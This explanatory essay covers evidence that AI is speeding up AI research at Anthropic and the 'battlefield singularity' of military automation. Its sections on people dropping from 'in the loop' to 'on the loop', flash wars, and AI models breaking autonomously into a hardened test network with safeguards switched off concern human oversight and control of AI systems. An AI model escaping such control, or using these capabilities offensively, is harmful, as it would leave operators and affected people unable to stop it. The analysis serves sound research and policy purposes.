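METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought AI's contribution had grown over time, and that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

If AI accounts for four fifths of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A company could therefore be moving at nearly twice its old pace while AI's own contribution was still well short of a doubling. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a doubling.

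The private version of the August report was less clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, since people who read only the public version could not know how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

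METR's result also falls short of what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed supply of computers and human researchers. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, though no faster than before, and nobody knows what would have happened to progress if that growth had stopped.

A laboratory could also double its speed with AI's help and then stay at that speed, which would not be an explosion. One year of data from one company can't show whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

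Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

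Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it might have wanted investors to think its research was speeding up. METR had no such incentive, and even its researchers thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

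Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that do not rely on benchmarks. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If AI were replacing researchers, a company would spend relatively more on computers and less on wages. A company could disclose this share without revealing its methods, but the share would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger training runs. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Anthropic has published one relevant number, which is that about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research went to safety during one week in July. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides that power, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

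### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed specialists in 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to take part, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

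The sample of 25 people was not random and probably leaned towards those who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Only one person developed the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort the answers into them. The numbers should not be taken as the opinion of the whole field.

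Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and one feared that colleagues would dismiss anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot.

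Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. The models behind METR's estimate fit that prediction. Seventeen also described a gradual path, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then takes over parts of projects, and eventually runs whole research cycles. Anthropic's ratings for August would put the company in the middle stage.

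Forecasts of the speed were less accurate. In his commentary on METR's report, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The failed forecasts are a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, but the extrapolation depends on AI learning to do the remaining parts of research as easily as it learned the parts it already does.

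Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman centres his sceptical case on this distinction in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and some of them make it better at rewriting itself. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what goal an optimisation process could follow to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

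Klainerman's argument fits the evidence from Anthropic so far. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But the argument is strongest against a fully autonomous loop. Progress in AI also comes from many small efficiency gains, which computers can measure and AI systems can search for. If people supplied the occasional great idea and AI did the rest, the loop could still speed up a great deal until new ideas became the bottleneck.

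### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Some people who run AI companies say the singularity is already here. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived.

An event horizon can suggest a point of no return as well as a limit to foresight. Altman offered evidence for neither in his June 2025 essay. He described daily life in the 2030s, which would be impossible beyond a true limit to prediction. He also said that scientists were reporting productivity gains. Those gains are evidence for accelerating change, although the reports have the same weakness as Anthropic's Slack polls.

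Altman claimed even less in July 2026, when he described a single exponential curve, whose percentage growth rate never changes. METR's estimate is better evidence of acceleration because it compares two periods and shows a faster pace in the second. It also fits the intelligence explosion more closely, since METR attributes most of the change to AI working on AI.

Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more limited claim than Altman's, warning that companies were handing more and more of the work on new models to AI. He wanted the whole industry to slow down. The evidence supports his claim that AI is doing more of this work. Altman's declaration is right in the sense of an intelligence explosion only if the speed-up keeps producing further speed-ups, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

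## The battlefield singularity: war too fast for human judgment

A battlefield singularity is the supposed point at which combat runs too fast for human thought to keep up. It is the usual form of the resemblance claim. It does not require superintelligence, since weapons that follow simple rules could be fast enough, so it is closest to the version of the singularity that concerns the limits of human foresight. It also does not require unbounded growth, because machines only need to become faster than people, whose speed of thought stays the same.

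### Chinese officers and AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) describes how the match made a deep impression on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose officers held seminars on what it meant for command.

Three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing published an article on China Military Online. He predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain could no longer keep up with the changing situation and people would have to give most decisions to intelligent machines. Machines would do most of the fighting, while humans remained as planners, administrators and commanders.

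Kania cites other Chinese writers from the same period:

| Date | Writer | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Pang Hongliang, National Defense University | A military revolution driven by AI is beginning |
| January 2017 | Yuan Yi, Academy of Military Science | AlphaGo shows that AI can do the kind of complex planning that war requires |
| June 2017 | Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao | Go resembles war, with the board as the battlefield and the player as the commander |
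| September 2017 | Li Renbo and Huang Jin | AI is not all-powerful, and the army should use it where it meets a real need |

Go is a poor model for Chen's predicted singularity, which depends on machines acting too quickly for people to keep up. Go players take turns, so a fast player cannot move twice while a slow one is thinking. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, which was evidence that machines could plan well.

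Kania named her report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, after the idea. She attributed it to "certain PLA thinkers", but all three notes to her main account of it cite Chen's article. She cautioned that the PLA had no official strategy for AI and that its officers probably disagreed.

Kania thought China was unlikely to move rapidly to full autonomy, though she saw reasons for and against its handing decisions to machines. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had predicted that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they regard people as the weak part of the system. Kania found that senior PLA commanders do distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. Such commanders might prefer software to junior officers, or be just as unwilling to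 give up control to software.

Later studies found a similar mixture. Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reported that PLA writers expected commanders and AI to make most decisions jointly, with people moving from the front to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The Beijing scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) agreed that AI would speed up decisions in combat, but described it as a tool that processes data by clear rules. They expected it to strengthen conventional deterrence between the great powers without upsetting nuclear stability.

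### Hyperwar

A similar idea appeared in the United States in July 2017, when the retired Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Husain and Allen's *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality* defines hyperwar as conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions. In the Second World War, the word referred to fighting on many fronts around the globe. Husain and Allen redefined it because they thought speed and simultaneous action would distinguish future war.

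They expected people to give broad instructions and machines to make the thousands of decisions needed to carry them out. Software does not tire and is easy to copy, so an army could have as many machine decision-makers as its computers could run. Machines could also bring scattered weapons together for an attack and disperse them before the enemy reacted.

In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that AI would shrink the decision loop "to nothingness". He still left humans the choice to start a war, and thought a person might keep approving each shot in smaller conflicts for the foreseeable future. He warned against both too little human control and too much. Husain ran a company that sold AI systems, so his forecast also served his business.

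Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, connected the Chinese and American ideas in *Hyperwar*, part of his book *Four Battlegrounds*. He quoted Chen's prediction and noted that Allen and Husain had described much the same development. He thought this development unlikely in the near or even the medium term.

In October 2025 Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Paul Scharre for the organisation 80,000 Hours. CNAS's announcement of the episode, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), said it would explain why "we are hurtling toward" a battlefield singularity. But Scharre himself expected the change to take several decades, with machines gradually taking over more of the fighting.

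### How people drop out of the decision loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation.

Suppose an army is hunting enemy guns. A drone spots a gun, analysts identify it, a commander approves an attack, and a crew carries it out. The times in this table are invented:

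| Stage | By hand | Automated, with human approval | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Judging | 3 minutes | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Deciding | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | almost none |
| Acting | 4 minutes | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total | 10 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

If enemy guns drive away five minutes after the drone spots them, the ten-minute loop is always too slow to hit them. Automation cuts the loop to two and a half minutes, which is fast enough even with a commander approving every attack. Then the enemy automates too, and its guns start leaving after one minute. The commander's approval still takes two minutes, which was a fifth of the original loop but is four fifths of the automated one. The other stages are already short, so the army has a strong reason to remove the approval.

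An army might first ask the commander to approve within ten seconds, for a total of 40 seconds. This is fast enough to catch the guns, but leaves the commander little time to question what the screen shows. The army might then let the weapon fire unless somebody objects. Military writers describe a person who approves each attack as "in the loop" and one who supervises as "on the loop". If an army has 200 automated weapons and each attacks every 30 seconds, a single supervisor has 400 attacks a minute to check. The supervisor can still object, but won't have time to look at most of them.

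People can lose control even earlier. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, warns that systems that only gather data and make recommendations can make their users overconfident. Kania asks whether someone who approves an attack is really in the loop if software produced most of the intelligence behind it.

Armies are also slow because orders pass through many people. Scharre points out that a squad usually has seven to fourteen soldiers and that most commanders direct three to five units, because people cannot keep track of many more. With ten soldiers in a squad and four units under each commander, a force of about 10,000 has five levels of command above the squad. If the commander at each level takes ten minutes to study an order and pass it on, the order takes fifty minutes to reach the squads. A swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate with one another,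 could do without these levels.

An army might automate even if its machines made worse decisions than people. Scharre quotes Work's question about how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Suppose human teams choose the right target 95 per cent of the time and machines 70 per cent, but the machines make five decisions for each human one. The machines would hit more than three times as many right targets and thirty times as many wrong ones. A government that cared mainly about destroying enemy guns might accept this, but one that feared killing its own troops or widening the war would find it much less attractive.

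Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence units have had systems that, once a person switches them on, can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval of each shot. Forces have rarely used these automatic modes in combat. American Patriot missile batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003. If a battlefield singularity only meant that some fighting was too fast for people, it would have begun about forty years ago. Scharre forecasts that this kind of fighting could spread from missile defence to an entire front.

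### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre worries that nobody could stop such fighting. He compares it to automated trading, where programs respond to one another in milliseconds and can drive prices down before people understand what is happening, as in the Flash Crash of May 2010. He calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

Suppose two groups of drones meet at a border, and each side has programmed its drones to answer any attack with twice as many shots. One drone fires a single shot by mistake. If each reply takes two seconds, the tenth comes 20 seconds after the first shot and consists of 1,024 shots. The drones are now fighting a battle that neither government chose to start, even though both programs worked as intended.

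After the 2010 crash, regulators could introduce automatic trading halts because exchanges control the trading on them and traders have to accept their rules. Most traders also want the market to survive. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which is impossible with a missile strike that has already landed. Two armies at war have no equivalent authority over them, and a pause would probably help whichever side was losing.

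A government can still put limits on its own weapons. If one side's drones had stopped after ten shots and waited for a human order, the exchange at the border would have ended within seconds. But those drones would be easy targets for an enemy without such a limit. Scharre considers circuit breakers for military AI vital, but admits he knows no good way to call a timeout in a war or limit its speed.

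The comparison with trading also exaggerates how quickly most fighting could spread. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, and the drones at the border would soon run out of ammunition. Cyberattacks are more like trading because they do not depend on moving vehicles or weapons. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare and to be most dangerous there.

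### Whether the faster side wins

Fast decisions help when a ship has seconds to stop a missile, but a campaign depends on much more than deciding quickly. Suppose a brigade takes 6 hours to plan an attack, 18 to get into position and 48 to bring up ammunition. If software made the plan instantly, the operation would still take 66 hours, down from 72.

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence. In October 2025 Scharre said there were tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people still controlled most of them remotely and they were not really cooperating with one another. He also said that the front lines were very static, partly because of the drones. Neither side could gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them and preparing a defence, so faster observation had slowed the war as a whole.

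Drones had an even larger effect at sea, where Ukraine largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. The boats succeeded because they were cheap enough to lose, and they did not need to be controlled by anything faster than human judgment.

One reply, suggested by Scharre's history of the First World War, is that the stalemate in Ukraine might end when armies learn to use swarms. Soldiers advancing over open ground faced an average of about two shots each in Napoleon's time, but by 1916 they could face 200. Armies kept using the old tactics, got stuck in the trenches, and adapted only by early 1918. Scharre also notes that in 1913, ten years after the first powered flight, armies used aeroplanes mainly for reconnaissance, and nothing about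 them suggested the bomber fleets of the Second World War. This is a good reason not to treat the drones of 2025 as the limit of what is possible, but it does not show that swarms will make wars faster.

Husain and Allen argue that robots would ease the problem of supply. Robots do not need food, clothing or medical evacuation, and they use little energy while they wait, so a robot army would need far fewer support troops for each fighting unit and would take a lot of traffic off the roads. But if drones are cheap enough to lose by the thousand, factories have to replace them and somebody has to bring the new ones to the front. The pace of a long war would still depend on how quickly replacements could be made and delivered.

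INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* makes a different case for speed. It argues that events now interact across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum faster than unaided people can follow, so the advantage would go to the side whose machines could combine all this information. This is a strong argument for giving commanders software that helps them understand a battle, but it does not follow that the software should also decide when to fire.

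Political decisions also set the pace of a war. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Scharre says that people will probably have to suffer and die before wars end, because ending a war is a political matter. If so, destroying an enemy's drones in an afternoon might only begin a longer war against its people. Speed could still take some political choices away from leaders, who might begin a limited conflict and then find that their weapons had widened it before they could meet.

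### Judgment and data

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reached almost the opposite conclusion from Chen. They argued in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and again in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), that more military AI would make people more important in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat machine learning as an easy way to make predictions. As predictions become easier to make, the things people need to use them, mainly good data and clear judgment about what matters, become more valuable. Businesses often have both, but armies in wartime may not, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy.

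Suppose a system predicts a 90 per cent chance that a building contains an enemy headquarters and a 10 per cent chance that it contains a family. One commander values destroying the headquarters at 10 points and counts killing the family as a loss of 100. On average the attack is worth 9 minus 10, or −1, so this commander should not attack. A second commander counts killing the family as a loss of only 50, which makes the attack worth 9 minus 5, or +4. Both commanders have the same prediction, and a faster or more accurate computer would not settle whose values are right.

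Scharre's example of the effect of bad data is VRYAN, a computer system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. It used signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in worthless information. Even with honest reports, nobody could have tested the system properly, because there were no surprise American attacks to compare its predictions with.

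Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem in 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly treated the warning as false. He needed time to think about whether the warning made sense, and a system that removed this delay would also have removed his chance to stop the mistake.

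Husain would reply that commanders can supply their judgment in advance. A government could decide how much risk to civilians it accepts, program the weapons accordingly, and let them operate without further human decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that people must decide what matters, but not that they must decide it again before every shot. Advance instructions work best for foreseen situations, such as a missile approaching a ship, and worst for unforeseen ones like the one Petrov faced.

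Their argument is also a few years old and concerns systems that predict. Current language models can compare options and explain a choice, which looks more like judgment. In an interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay himself asked when people would automate judgment and whether parts of it would always resist automation. He is more sceptical about the general excitement over AI. Lindsay (2023) points out that military writers have been predicting autonomous weapons for over fifty years, and that such excitement has often led to periods when research stalled.

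### Doubts inside the Chinese army

Chinese officers have continued to discuss these problems. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), published by the US National Defense University's press, Japanese army colonel Koichiro Takagi examined about 370 articles on military theory published in the newspaper *PLA Daily* in 2023. He found that 132 of them discussed AI, and 40 of those suggested uses for it in military decisions.

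Many writers hoped that AI would speed up command. Some expected it to improve human decisions at first, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. They cited AI's high scores on the American bar exam and in the Biology Olympiad as evidence that it could surpass most commanders. Those exams have clear questions and correct answers, so high scores on them are weak evidence of an ability to command.

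Other articles raised serious doubts. Reconnaissance produces huge amounts of data without the labels that machine learning often needs, and the enemy plants false information. One writer thought a system would have to learn within minutes or even seconds to keep up with a battle, and that only quantum computers could make this possible. Writers also feared that weapons might get out of control, strike first by accident, or turn a crisis into a war before political leaders could respond.

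Some of these articles said that humans would rule the battlefield until the technological singularity, and that AI would not surpass human intelligence before then. In 2016 Chen had expected machines to make most decisions because combat would become too fast for people. The later articles set a much stricter condition, since they also required machines to become more intelligent than people.

Takagi concluded that the PLA understood the dangers but was betting that AI would create new forms of war in which the old problems no longer mattered. Its writers compared those problems to the horse manure in London's streets, which was a serious problem until cars replaced horses. Takagi compared the bet to Giulio Douhet's theory in the 1920s that bombing alone could force a country to surrender. Aircraft changed war enormously, but in the Second World War no country surrendered solely because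 of strategic bombing, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. Enemies would likewise look for ways to deceive or disable fast weapons.

### Larger claims

Some writers have gone beyond fast combat. Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop and eventually falling off it. His companion article, *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), imagines a future AI, called a singleton, that could disrupt war itself, so that states might no longer use it for political ends. The first article extends a change visible in missile defence, but the second depends on an AI that does not exist, so evidence from current battlefields can hardly test it.

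Ridvan Bariiev's *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) claims that physical and abstract battlefields will merge and that human imagination and algorithms will become a single reality. Victory would go to the side that kept its own "coherence" while causing "decoherence" in the enemy. Bariiev borrows these terms from quantum physics but mostly argues by analogy, comparing the coming era to the rise of farming and the sudden spread of new animal forms in the Cambrian period. He also attributes Chen's prediction to the Chinese defence ministry, which makes one officer's article look like official policy.

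His best evidence comes from Ukraine, which he calls a potential "cradle" of singularity warfare. Ukraine gave its drone makers a lot of independence, and they quickly changed their designs to suit soldiers at the front. He also quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that methods of fighting change every month and that an army that falls a few weeks behind suffers higher losses. Even this fast pace of weapons development leaves people weeks to respond, whereas Chen's singularity would leave them seconds or less.

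## Whether military computing is an intelligence explosion

Combat can become too fast for human thought without any machine becoming more intelligent, so speed alone does not make military computing a case of an intelligence explosion or a singularity. In *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, Danaylov (2009) linked the armed robots of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to the singularity, but conceded that arming machines could not by itself threaten human dominance. He thought the danger came from arming them while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were advancing together.

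### Four tests

The definition of an intelligence explosion suggests four tests for a real system. The tests are this reference's own.

1. Design: what the system produces improves the design of its successor.
2. Compounding: the gain leads to further gains over several rounds.
3. Generality: the ability that improves is broad enough to include designing machines.
4. Superiority: the result passes human ability.

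The superiority test comes from Good's conclusion that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The test means little unless it covers general ability, since a pocket calculator exceeds human ability at arithmetic. Helping to make a successor is also different from designing it. Lathes have long cut the parts for more accurate lathes, and the gains in accuracy compounded, but people designed the new lathes.

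The three versions of the singularity require different tests:

| Version | Design | Compounding | Generality | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Only loosely: technology must help people produce more technology | Yes | No | No |
| Limit to prediction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accelerating change is the easiest version of the singularity to satisfy, and military computers have contributed to it along with civilian ones. The version defined by a limit to prediction requires minds more intelligent than people, however those minds came about. A battlefield singularity doesn't have to meet any of the four tests in full, because it only requires machines to be faster than people.

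### Machines that people redesigned

Colossus, the codebreaking machine that Good worked with, began operating at Bletchley Park in early 1944. An improved version followed in June and processed messages about five times as fast. While using the first machine, Good and his colleague Donald Michie found that it could also help with another stage of breaking the cipher, and engineers built equipment for that stage into later machines. Using one Colossus therefore led to improvements in the next, but people noticed the possibility and designed the circuits. Colossus passes the superiority test only for counting patterns, and it fails the other three tests.

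SAGE, the North American air-defence network, began operating in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to computers with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes. The computers tracked aircraft and worked out courses for interceptors, while operators selected targets by pointing light guns at their screens. People working with paper charts could not have combined so many reports in time. But the network still used the same kind of computer in the early 1980s, so tracking aircraft for about 25 years had not led to a better system for tracking them.

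SAGE did help later computers indirectly. The US Air Force no longer needed an expensive computer it had intended as a backup for the network. Partly to use it, officials started a research programme in June 1961 at ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (later DARPA). That programme grew into the office that paid for much of the early American research on AI. SAGE's influence came through officials' decisions and budgets, and nothing it calculated went into the design of a later machine.

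Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began installing on its ships in 1980, uses a feedback loop to aim. Its radar tracks both the incoming missile and the gun's own bullets, and its computer keeps correcting the aim to bring the two together. Early versions fired 50 bullets a second, and no human gunner could make the corrections in time. The loop improves the aim during one engagement but starts over in the next, so the gun does not get better with use. The loop also does not contribute to the design of the gun's replacement.

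### The Strategic Computing programme

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme (1983–1993) came closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because machine intelligence was its goal. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes the programme as a billion-dollar effort to advance several technologies together. It paid for new computer architectures and gallium arsenide chips. It also offered the Air Force an intelligent assistant for pilots, the Navy battle-management software and the Army robotic vehicles.

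The planners expected these applications to advance the technology by showing engineers what it still lacked. This was a feedback loop, but people had to carry out every step. To pass the design test, the programme would have needed a system like the pilot's assistant to help design the next chip or assistant.

The robotic vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed at the time, though DARPA's contests in the 2000s led to early self-driving cars. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, describes the programme's results as mixed and suggests that it may have met bottlenecks nobody could then overcome. Strategic Computing is weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, because it never produced a machine good enough at research to test whether the loop would run.

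### Learning to fight and to find targets

Systems that learn are harder to classify, because they improve without anyone rewriting them. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors could not always provide.

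The program had learned by fighting enormous numbers of simulated duels against other programs. As each program improved, it gave the others harder practice, so gains could compound for many rounds. The program also surpassed human ability, at least in the simulator. But it fails the generality test, because even if it had become a thousand times better at dogfighting, people would still have had to invent the next learning method, as they did after AlphaGo.

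After the victory in the simulator, it took about three years for such software to fly mock dogfights in a real aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried safety pilots. AI software first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, though the organisers did not announce a winner. By then, the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

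Software that helps find targets can learn from its use in the field. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. American forces used Maven's software to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

Suppose analysts correct the software's mistakes, engineers train a new version on the corrections, and each version misses half as many vehicles as the one before. If the first misses 20 per cent, the version after ten rounds of retraining misses about 0.02 per cent. Analysts must then check about a thousand times as much video to collect the same number of corrections. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier or quicker, but here corrections become harder to collect as the software improves, and even perfect software of this kind would only find vehicles.

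### AI in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the hardest case, because armed forces use them and the AI systems that can carry them out also write software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber ability since 2023. According to AISI, the best models available in spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Like METR, AISI measures time horizons, but for cyber tasks and at an 80 per cent success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate from February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. At the faster rate, the horizon would take just over two years to grow from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. But by spring 2026, Anthropic's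 Mythos Preview was already completing all six of the tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to show how much further its ability extends.

AISI then built a harder test, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

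Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The result is strong evidence that the models can get into a fairly secure network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while a competent security team was looking for them.

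The growth seems to come mostly from general model progress. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period, close to its own figure for cyber tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The two Astra models are also general-purpose systems.

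Similar doubling times could be a coincidence, so the account of how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview is better evidence, though it covers only one model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Measures of general ability also jumped with Mythos Preview, so this lead may not reflect a special advance in cyber skill.

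Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies that used the model to secure their software, and some older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily checked code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

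DARPA's cyber contest also relied on civilian models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 per cent, and repaired 43 of them. A year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave over $1 million in credits for their models. The teams also improved their own software between the rounds, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from better models.

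The general models come closer to passing the four tests than anything built for a weapon. AI companies use them to write and test code for their successors, and METR thinks this has already helped speed up progress at Anthropic. But using the models to break into networks does not improve the next model, and the companies could have kept improving them in much the same way without it.

Some of the behaviour AISI saw is still relevant to the generality test. Help Net Security quotes AISI as reporting that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AI research requires the same skills, so the cyber results are useful evidence about the civilian feedback loop, although they measure one of its products rather than the loop itself.

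| Case | Design | Compounding | Generality | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (1944) | No | No | No | At counting patterns |
| SAGE (1958) | No | No | No | At combining radar reports |
| Phalanx (1980) | No | No | No | At reacting quickly |
| Strategic Computing (1983–1993) | No | No | A goal, but not achieved | No |
| AlphaDogfight and the X-62A (2020–2023) | Only by providing practice | Yes, in training | No | In a simulator |
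| AI-assisted targeting (since 2017) | Only through corrected mistakes | Weakens with success | No | At searching large amounts of video |
| AI in cyberattacks (2024–2026) | Yes, but through general AI research | Not yet shown | Partly | On some tasks |

### Speed of use and speed of improvement

Most of the confusion about whether military computing is an intelligence explosion comes from conflating how quickly a system does its job (its speed of use) with how quickly a better system replaces it (its speed of improvement). A weapon may act in milliseconds but have a generation time of years, because its successor takes that long to design, test and buy. This distinction, and the conclusion that only the speed of improvement matters for an intelligence explosion, are this reference's own inference from the definitions and the growth models.

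The Phalanx gun has been fast since 1980, but its makers took eight years to release a major upgrade, in 1988, and eleven more to release another, in 1999, which could also fire at small boats. GPT-6.2 Astra is very slow by comparison and needed most of a day to break into one network. But OpenAI improves its models much faster, releasing new ones months apart.

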